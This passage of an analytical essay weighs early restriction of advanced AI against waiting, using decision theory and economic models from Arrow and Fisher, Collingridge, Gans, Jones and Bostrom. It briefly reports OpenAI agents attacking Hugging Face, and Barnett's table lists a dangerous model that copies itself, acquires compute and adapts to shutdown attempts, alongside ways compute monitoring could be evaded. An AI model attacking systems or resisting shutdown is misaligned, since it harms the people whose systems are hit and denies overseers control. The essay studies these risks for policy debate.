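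Steel's answer to the contradiction is the consistency test, which works well for his main example, climate change. He argues that unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, so only the warming looks like a catastrophe. Manson objects in his review that this example is too easy. Steel never explains what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, or how to compare the two, and he would need to do so in a case where each side could reasonably call the outcome it fears a catastrophe.

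AI is such a case, and the secret breach is especially awkward for supporters of a ban. They can't dismiss the resulting catastrophe as far-fetched, because it is the same loss of control that they want to prevent. They can only ask for evidence that somebody would break the ban without being caught. The consistency test therefore leads to the right question, but it doesn't establish how much evidence that this would happen is enough to reject the ban.

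Randall's point about unequal risks is more helpful here. The least careful developer exists whether or not there is a ban. In the matrix, a ban that holds is 1,020 units better than continuing when machines prove uncontrollable, while a ban that someone secretly breaks is only 200 units worse. Supporters of the ban can therefore accept a considerable chance of a breach if the danger is large enough.

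A war over enforcement is a stronger objection, because it could happen even if the machines would have been harmless. If such a war were worth −1,000, restricting would have a possible regret of 1,100, compared with 1,020 for continuing, so minimax regret would favor continuing. Advocates of a ban backed by force therefore have to show that war is much less likely than loss of control. A request for research into ways of pacing development, like the one in the employees' letter of July 2026, passes the consistency test far more easily, since it is hard to describe a plausible catastrophe that such research would cause.

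## Why restrict early instead of waiting for better evidence?

Both sides would like better evidence about whether people could keep control of more capable machines. Supporters of early restriction want developers to hold back until that evidence exists, because nobody can undo a catastrophe and people may lose the power to restrain machines while they look for proof. Opponents think that most of the evidence will come from building and using the machines, and that a pause would therefore teach people very little.

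### What an open choice is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that preserves a redwood forest this year can still log it next year, but it can't undo the logging. If people may soon learn how much the forest is worth to them, preserving it is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even for someone who has no special dislike of risk and only maximises expected value.

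Suppose that developing an advanced machine now has a 95% chance of yielding 100 and a 5% chance of yielding −1,000, while never developing it yields nothing. Developing now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. The developer could instead pause, which costs 10 and reveals with probability q whether the machine is safe. If the pause reveals the truth, she develops the machine only if it is safe, which is worth 95 on average. If it reveals nothing, she goes ahead anyway and expects 45. Pausing is therefore worth

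−10 + 95q + 45(1 − q) = 35 + 50q

which is more than 45 only if q exceeds 0.2. The quasi-option value is 50q, the expected loss from a disaster multiplied by the chance of discovering the danger in time to avoid it.

The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could repair 80% of the damage afterwards, the quasi-option value would be only 10q, and even a pause certain to reveal the truth would only break even. The result also depends on the probability of disaster. If it were 2% instead of 5%, q would have to exceed 0.5 for a pause to be worthwhile.

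A pause that reveals nothing new can still be worthwhile if safety researchers use the time to make the machine less dangerous. In the example, they would have to cut the chance of disaster from 5% to below about 4.1%. So the dispute is largely about what people would learn or fix during a pause, and people who agree on the danger can still disagree about that.

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but accepts a version for irreversible harm. He thinks a regulator who doesn't know how likely an irreversible loss is should give up something to keep the option of preventing it while she learns more. She should give up no more than the option is worth, which is 50q in the example. Sunstein also points out that precautions cause irreversible losses of their own. If a patient dies while a pause delays a cure, that loss is permanent too, so irreversibility doesn't automatically favour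 restriction.

### Control gets harder with time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the other reason for acting early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and Butler's professor was worried about the second half when he wrote about dependence on machines. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they turn out to harm learning.

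The dilemma doesn't by itself favour early restriction, because people who act early don't know what to restrict. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended technologies and designs that people can correct later. For AI, that would mean protecting the ability to stop.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose that ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more capable AI. He assumes that governments would restrain AI mainly by limiting the computing power used to train a system (a compute threshold), and that they would enforce the limit by monitoring large clusters of chips. He lists fifteen developments that would weaken or defeat this plan and judges how easily people could reverse each one.

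| Development | How it weakens control | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips spread | Smugglers, small buyers and military sites hold chips that inspectors can't find | With difficulty |
| Chip production spreads | More factories make advanced chips, so new chips are harder to trace | With difficulty |
| Operators defeat the monitoring | Rival states stop trusting it and demand more intrusive checks | Yes |
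| Distributed training improves | Developers train one large model across many small clusters that nobody monitors | With difficulty |
| Algorithms improve | Developers need less computing power to reach the same capability | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | Capability comes from a more efficient design, or from running a model for longer, instead of from a large training run | Almost impossible |
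| Research restrictions fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret, and methods keep improving | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases or steals a dangerous model | Anyone with a small cluster can run it | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model operates on its own | It acquires computing power, copies itself and adapts to attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
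| Society depends on AI | Restraint costs more, and voters may oppose it | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | No state can be confident that its rivals are complying | Yes |
| Nobody punishes violations | States have less reason to comply | Yes |
| World politics changes | More countries develop frontier AI, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

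Progress in algorithms is hard to reverse because people can't unlearn a method. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in three years would take about 3,700 at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. Inspectors who look only for large clusters would eventually miss such training runs.

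Dangerous models are hard to control once they exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves copies on many chips. A company that deleted a model could not prove to a rival government that it had done so. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could help build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. Under that definition, governments would have to act well before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

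The developments also make each other worse. Hidden chips matter more as algorithms improve, because each hidden cluster can then train a more capable model. Monitoring becomes more intrusive as it has to cover smaller clusters, so states are more likely to refuse it.

But not everything on the list is getting worse. Barnett thinks a way to make advanced chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge soon. He rates most of the political obstacles as reversible, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A serious incident could make governments more willing to accept inspections of data centres, and researchers may develop better ways to monitor chips. The employees' letter of July 2026 said that the tools for pacing AI do not exist yet, so in that respect control could be easier in a few years.

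Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require AI companies to report on capabilities and incidents, and start talks between the United States and China. These measures would make a later restriction possible without slowing anyone down much today. But they wouldn't stop algorithms from improving or a company from training a dangerous model. If either is likely to make restraint impossible soon, governments would have to restrict development itself.

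The worked example shows what the power to stop is worth. Suppose the developer goes ahead but watches for danger, with probability q of seeing it before it does any harm and probability s of then being able to stop it. Going ahead is worth 45 + 50qs. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.8, that is 65, compared with 60 for a pause with the same q. If s has dropped to 0.2, going ahead is worth only 50, and the pause is better. Measures that kept s at 0.8 instead of 0.2 would be worth 15 to a developer who planned to go ahead.

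### Would a pause teach anything?

Opponents of early restriction say that developers learn how to make machines safe by building and using them. A laboratory can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try. Amodei complained about the 2023 pause that researchers learn little about strong models by studying weak ones, and his complaint could apply to any pause in training. On this view, q is close to zero.

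Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) say in *Technology Speed Limits* that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The paper came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens the claim about harm but supports the one about learning, since nobody could have studied such an attack using the models of 2023.

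This is a strong objection to pausing before there is anything useful to study. It is weaker once developers have models whose behaviour they don't understand, because researchers can keep testing those models while nobody trains a stronger one. The value of q therefore depends on when the pause starts and what people do during it. Learning by building also has a limit if the danger is permanent loss of control, because people may not get the decisive evidence until they have already lost control.

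Another objection is that early rules target the wrong thing. A regulator has to restrict something she can measure, and computing power is convenient. But developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, and Barnett himself lists this among the changes that could make a compute threshold obsolete. A threshold set too early could delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones developed in other ways.

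Collingridge's dilemma applies to rules as well as machines. Regulators can revise a bad rule, but once companies have organised their business around a threshold and officials have built an agency to enforce it, both have reasons to keep it. An expiry date reduces this problem, as does letting an agency revise the rule without new legislation. The objection is therefore more serious for a detailed permanent law than for a short pause.

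### When unused hardware piles up

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training larger models but chip factories keep running, unused computing power accumulates, which is known as a hardware overhang. When the pause ends, companies can use all of it at once, and capability may jump past levels it would otherwise have passed through slowly. Society would then have less time to notice problems at each level.

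The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate the size of the effect. In the model, a leading AI company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Quadrupling the computing power spent on research doubles the speed of research.

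During a 12-month pause, the company's computing power grows fourfold. If it then spends half of that power on capability research, as usual, it works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause. On these assumptions, it makes the same progress in about 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the final result by only about five months, and everyone has less time to react to advances along the way.

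This jump isn't inevitable. Gan points out that after a year's delay the company could follow its original schedule, one year late, with only an eighth of its computing power, and use much of the rest for safety research. Whether the extra hardware is dangerous or useful therefore depends on the rules after the pause. A government can prevent a jump by lifting the limits gradually instead of all on the same day, if it can still enforce the remaining ones. A pause may also reduce demand for chips, so that fewer accumulate.

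The overhang objection partly conflicts with the claim that researchers would learn nothing during a pause. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while training is paused, safety research can improve too. The objection is strongest against a pause that lets companies buy chips and develop better methods but gives nobody a reason to work on safety.

### What the economists assume

Economists have formalised the choice between going slowly and learning fast, and they reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose output grows faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. The planner, who maximises society's expected welfare,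 should adopt the new technology in a sector only when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

Here μ is the probability she currently gives to a disaster coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. If μ starts at 5% and λ is 10% a year, μ falls to about 1.9% after ten years without one. She therefore adopts the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and speeds up as μ falls.

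In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. Fast growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. They find that companies adopt too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage.

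The case for delay assumes that people learn about a technology's harms over time, no matter how many of them use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead models learning through use. In his two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover whether it is harmful. If they can reverse adoption, adopting AI everywhere at once may be worthwhile, because they get the benefits early and can stop if it goes badly.

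The risk a planner should accept can depend heavily on whether she can learn from using AI and then withdraw it. Suppose AI yields 100 in each period if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful, and she values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, she would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 9.1%. If she can learn through use and withdraw the technology, she should adopt it fully at any chance below about 16%. (The formula printed in Gans's draft gives 19%, but it contains a sign error.) If she can learn but can't withdraw it, she should adopt it fully at once only when the chance is no more than 5%. At 8%, she should start at a little under 60% of full scale and wait for more evidence.

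Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the result by saying that learning in the real world turns the precautionary argument "on its head". Its examples are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratories can't easily measure these harms, and a country can survive them. Gans's assumptions fit such harms well, but they fit a permanent loss of control badly, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. Gans acknowledges that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems with general intelligence, not the prediction tools he has in mind.

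In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them. This works if the danger shows up on a small scale and stays there, but an AI system that can copy itself to other computers may not stay inside the experiment. In another paper, Gans finds that liability for harm already done often works better than restrictions in advance, but courts couldn't make a company pay after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system.

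Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as she learns more, setting it at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a related result for a tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments.

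The proof assumes that nobody can reverse the technology and that the company is more willing than society to take risks. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can punish any breach severely enough to deter it. The result supports a speed limit that changes with the evidence, but it doesn't determine how strict that limit should be today. If the regulator would herself stop development for a year, the best limit for that year is zero.

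Gan's model mainly concerns how fast safety research reduces danger, not finding out whether the danger exists. He takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. To meet the ceiling, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. That takes at least 17.2 months even if the company uses all its computing power for safety, and the regulator has only 30 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

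If it is at least 69% as productive, one policy does keep them. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule with all its spare computing power going to safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan derives these numbers from other people's judgments and doesn't offer them as estimates, and the 75% is much higher than most AI researchers would accept. His central point, which doesn't depend on the 75%, is that a pause is valuable only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

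### Restricting only after a failed test

A conditional commitment is a promise to restrict development if a test shows that a system is dangerous. It is a middle position between restricting now and carrying on, and it appeals to both sides because developers can keep building and learning while the tests come out well, and people who fear a catastrophe get a restriction when there is evidence for one. But it works only if developers keep the promise when doing so is against their interests, and companies have sometimes changed their commitments.

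Even a promise that everyone keeps is only as good as the test. In the worked example, let q be the chance that a test detects a dangerous machine, and s the chance that the restriction then comes in time. Suppose the test also wrongly condemns one safe machine in ten. Developing under the commitment is then worth

95 × 0.9 − 50(1 − qs) = 35.5 + 50qs

which is more than the 45 from developing without a test only if q × s exceeds 0.19. A test that detects 80% of dangerous machines passes easily if the restriction always comes in time, but fails if it comes in time less than about 24% of the time.

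Barnett doubts that tests will give enough warning. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, and researchers can't easily translate a benchmark score into a level of risk. Governments may pass a point of no return before they realize it. Testing a finished model is also too late for one of the dangers he lists, because a company that has trained a dangerous model can't prove that it has deleted the model.

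Tests have already had trouble keeping up with the most capable models, which METR found had outgrown its task suite. The attack on Hugging Face, however, was a fairly clear warning about AI agents and hacking, and people contained it. Dangers that grow through small failures are much easier to test for than a danger that first appears in a model already able to resist control.

Developers can allow for some delay by setting the limit below the level they fear. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and that it takes six months to test a model, agree on what the result means and stop development. By then the newest models could have a horizon about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). Developers would therefore have to set the limit at little more than a third of the dangerous horizon, and nobody knows what the dangerous horizon is. A wider safety margin also makes a conditional commitment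 more like an early restriction.

People who make such a commitment must also decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. If developers may continue, the commitment gives little protection against dangers that tests measure badly. If developers must stop until someone shows that the system is safe, they carry the burden of proof that the Wingspread Statement would put on them, and an inconclusive result has much the same effect as a ban.

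## What benefits would early restriction give up?

Suppose more capable machines would have led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2032, but a restriction on AI delays it until 2037. Millions of people would die of the disease in those five years. They would be victims of the restriction, just as people killed by a dangerous machine would be victims of its makers, but they would be much harder to identify because nobody would know that the cure could have come sooner. Other people would stay poor longer than they needed to.

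These losses are foregone benefits, which people would have obtained without the restriction. Butler's professor admitted that his remedy would cause terrible suffering, but he was taking away engines that people already used. Most of the benefits that a restriction on AI would take away don't exist yet, so their value is nearly as uncertain as the danger.

### The case for going ahead

Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome human limits, proposed a "proactionary principle" in the mid-2000s to replace the precautionary one. He thinks the freedom to innovate is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to justify doing so, and should count the opportunities that would be lost. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement. But More allows restrictions when a harm is severe and reasonably probable, and a 5% chance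 of human extinction might well qualify.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer similarly argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear. He says that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes from ever happening. Like Gans's case for learning through use, this argument applies better to repairable harms than to a permanent loss of control.

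The technology investor Marc Andreessen goes furthest, claiming in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He assumes that AI would have saved these people and not killed them, which is the point in dispute. He also invests in AI companies. Still, he is right that regulators tend to overlook this kind of harm. Officials get blamed when a dangerous product they approved kills people, but seldom for deaths caused by delaying a good one.

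### Delay, loss and what stays legal

Supporters of restriction often reply that it only delays the benefits. The strength of this reply depends on the benefit and on whether the restriction ever ends.

| Benefit | Under a temporary restriction | Under a permanent ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems already in use | People keep them | People keep them |
| New specialised systems, such as tools for designing drugs | People get them on time if the rules exempt them, and late if not | People get them if the rules exempt them |
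| Cures that only far more capable machines could find | Later patients get them, but people who die first never do | Nobody gets them |
| Much faster economic growth | People get rich later | Growth continues at whatever rate permitted systems allow |
| Help against another disaster, such as a pandemic | People go without it if the disaster comes too soon | People go without it |

If restriction delays a cure for a disease by five years, later patients still benefit, but people who die of the disease during the delay lose that benefit entirely. A temporary restriction can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes one way this might happen. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait another few decades. By the time they are old, a new group with the same reasons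 for waiting has replaced them.

The objection from lost benefits is weaker when people can get those benefits from systems that stay legal. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) mentions protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images as existing uses of AI, and none of them requires superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence gives up less if permitted systems can do more for medicine.

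Medical progress could make it less dangerous to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without help from superintelligence. They could then delay superintelligence for 50 years and face less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. He doubts that medicine will progress so fast, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide.

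AI also seems to increase activity much more than results, as METR's figures for Anthropic suggest. Medicine may well show a similar gap, since proposing ten times as many drugs doesn't make patients respond any sooner in a trial. This is a reason to expect smaller benefits over the next few years than Andreessen does. But delay would still do harm, because even if every cure needs ten years of trials, a cure discovered a year late will reach patients a year late.

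### What does a year cost in lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, so roughly 0.75% of people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone if developers go ahead now, and p′ the chance if they wait a year. More of the people now alive survive if developers wait, provided that

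p − p′ > 0.0075 × (1 − p′)

When p′ is small, the right-hand side is about 0.75 percentage points, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than that.

If the danger starts at 5%, safety researchers would have to cut it by roughly one seventh, to about 4.3%, during a year's delay, which is demanding but not absurd. If the danger is only 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, even removing it completely would not make up for the deaths from a year's delay, and people should accept a delay of six months at most. So someone who thinks the danger is small and is very optimistic about what AI will do for medicine has a good reason to oppose even short pauses.

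If advanced AI would prevent only a third of deaths, the break-even reduction falls to 0.25 points. It also depends on how many years of life the survivors gain. Many of the people who die each year are old, and a cure for one disease might give them another ten years, whereas a catastrophe would take about forty years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the break-even reduction drops from 0.75 points to about 0.19. If AI could make old people young again, they would have as much to gain as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.75.

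This calculation leaves out better health and greater wealth, which count in favour of going ahead. It also leaves out people not yet born.

### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has assessed what delaying technology would lose, with and without counting future generations. *Astronomical waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts from the claim that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable part of the universe, so every year of delay loses a vast number of lives worth living. It nevertheless concludes that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should focus on making technology as safe as possible rather than developing it as fast as possible.

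Suppose that people could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would take away 1% of that future, and a one-point increase in the chance of extinction would take away the same share in expectation. By this reasoning, a restriction that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years, and deaths during a pause of a year or two would count for very little.

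The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during a risky operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left to live. He thinks that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

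| Expected years of life left | Superintelligence goes well | Superintelligence kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Launch it now | 1,400 | 0 |
| Never launch it | 40 | 40 |

Launching gives people a longer life on average if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any probability of catastrophe, p, up to about 97%. Maximin still rules out launching, because 40 years is better than none. But minimax regret now favours launching, since the largest possible regret is 40 years for launching and 1,360 for refusing. In the earlier matrix for the machine argument, the loss from a catastrophe was far larger than the gain from success, whereas here a catastrophe takes away only the 40 years that each person had left.

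The 97% figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the year before it, the highest acceptable risk would be about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. The 97% figure also comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, and few supporters of a pause want to prevent a launch forever.

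Bostrom therefore goes on to ask how long people should wait if safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. The number of years to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that is negative. In effect, people should wait for as long as another year of research reduces the risk by more than the deaths it costs. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

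| Fall in risk per year | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

A 10% fall in risk here means a fall from 20% to 18%, not to 10%. The waits are longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because people gain nothing by waiting if research hardly reduces the risk, and they don't need to wait long if it works very fast.

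Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 years of remaining life. This makes waiting look considerably more harmful than it is. Applied to the world's population, that rate would mean over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people are young enough that they are very unlikely to die soon, even though they have only a few decades left. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives a best wait of roughly ten years instead of eight months when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk is 5% and halves each year, the wait rises from seven months to more than two years. If it is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is still best.

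In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. He assumes safety research then cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best wait before using it is about 1.3 years. It may even be best to hurry until the system is ready, so that this productive period starts sooner. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Amodei, he thinks a pause is most useful late in development. But the advice to hurry depends on these rates of progress, which nobody has measured, and on developers actually stopping once the system is ready.

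Bostrom has not changed his mind about future generations. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves them for later work and makes no policy recommendation. When readers of the online version complained that its moral outlook was too narrow, he answered that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical view and would not defend that part as correct by itself. One reader pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about the distant future. Both could be right, because people can give the future much less weight than utilitarians do and still not want to gamble it away.

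### How much risk is growth worth?

The objection from lost benefits is partly about money and partly about survival, and Jones's work is useful because it separates the two. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but also has a chance δ of killing everyone each year. People should keep using it as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, which is five times the normal American rate, people should stop immediately if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%. If the risk is lower they should start, but v increases as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Eventually they should stop.

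How soon they should stop depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

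Jones also considers a single risk that people take once, when they adopt the technology. They break even when that risk equals

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI if people survive)

The table shows the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what AI achieves.

| Value of γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate |
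|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth turns out to be worth surprisingly little when γ is above 1, because well-being then has a ceiling. For this case the break-even risk is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

where g₀ is the growth rate without AI and d is the rate at which future years lose weight, after allowing for births and deaths. Jones sets both at 2%. With γ at 2 and v at 6, the risk is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. Raising either γ or v lowers it.

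Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. If AI also halved the death rate, and so doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200, people could reasonably accept a risk of more than a quarter even with γ at 3. In a talk, Jones (2025) illustrated the difference by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, whereas a person who dies of cancer is as dead as one killed by AI. So the objection is much stronger when it appeals to medicine than when it appeals to economic growth.

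Jones finds that if AI would halve the death rate, and people give the future much more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This seems to contradict what Bostrom wrote in 2003, but the two make different comparisons. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Without AI, every later generation lives a shorter life, which matters more to people who care more about later generations. Bostrom's utilitarians expect to get the technology eventually and only have to decide how long to wait. Caring about the future is therefore a reason both to want advanced AI at some point and to be patient about it.

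Jones recognises that it might be better to delay AI for as long as people can still make it safer. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds this possibility to the model. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause is best for certain parameter values.

### What is safety worth in money?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He begins with the fact that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. He also points out that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

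If s is the share of national income to spend on safety, his rule is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%. In his main example, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade, and the average across many simulations with different assumptions is over 8%. These results give no weight to future generations. They depend on guesses about how much spending reduces the risk, and the best amount may be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

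The same value of life can be used to weigh the cost of a restriction against the risk it reduces. Suppose that slowing AI progress cost Americans 5% of their output each year for ten years, or about $42,500 per person in total. The restriction would be worth that cost if it lowered everyone's chance of being killed by AI by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is incomplete because it leaves out the lives that AI would have saved during those ten years.

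### Who gains, and who agreed to the risk?

These calculations use averages, but people differ widely in how much they lose by waiting. According to Bostrom, a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in the next year. For her, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI justifies a delay of roughly a decade. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, it justifies a delay of about five weeks. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence earlier than the young and comfortable. He argues that if society gives priority to the worst off, it has a further reason to hurry.

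The argument from lost benefits is fairly strong for the sick but weaker for the poor. Jones points out that poor people have more reason to gamble on growth, because extra income is worth most to them. But they can benefit only if the gains reach them, and new medicines often reach poor countries years late. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country in AI might gain more than others, and that the people who build AI might gain disproportionate profits and glory. The people who decide how fast to go may therefore be the ones with the most to gain from speed, while a catastrophe would kill everyone.

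An average can also hide how unevenly years of life are distributed. If a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 56 years, which is more than 40. The launch would pass the life expectancy test, but almost nobody would think it right to sacrifice most of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom's more detailed models value extra years less as lives get longer, but they still count a person's risk of death the same whether she would die alone or with everyone else. Jones does this too, but he notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

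Nobody has asked most of these people whether they want to take the gamble. The comparison with surgery works badly here, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and one patient's refusal doesn't prevent another from having the operation. With superintelligence, one company would expose everybody to the risk at once. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the analysis ignores the patient's own wishes, including the wish that the world should not end. Bostrom replied that working out the consequences of an operation can help a patient to decide, whoever has the final say. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say. Some people whom the argument is meant to favour reject it outright. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician who worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the position abhorrent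 in present circumstances.

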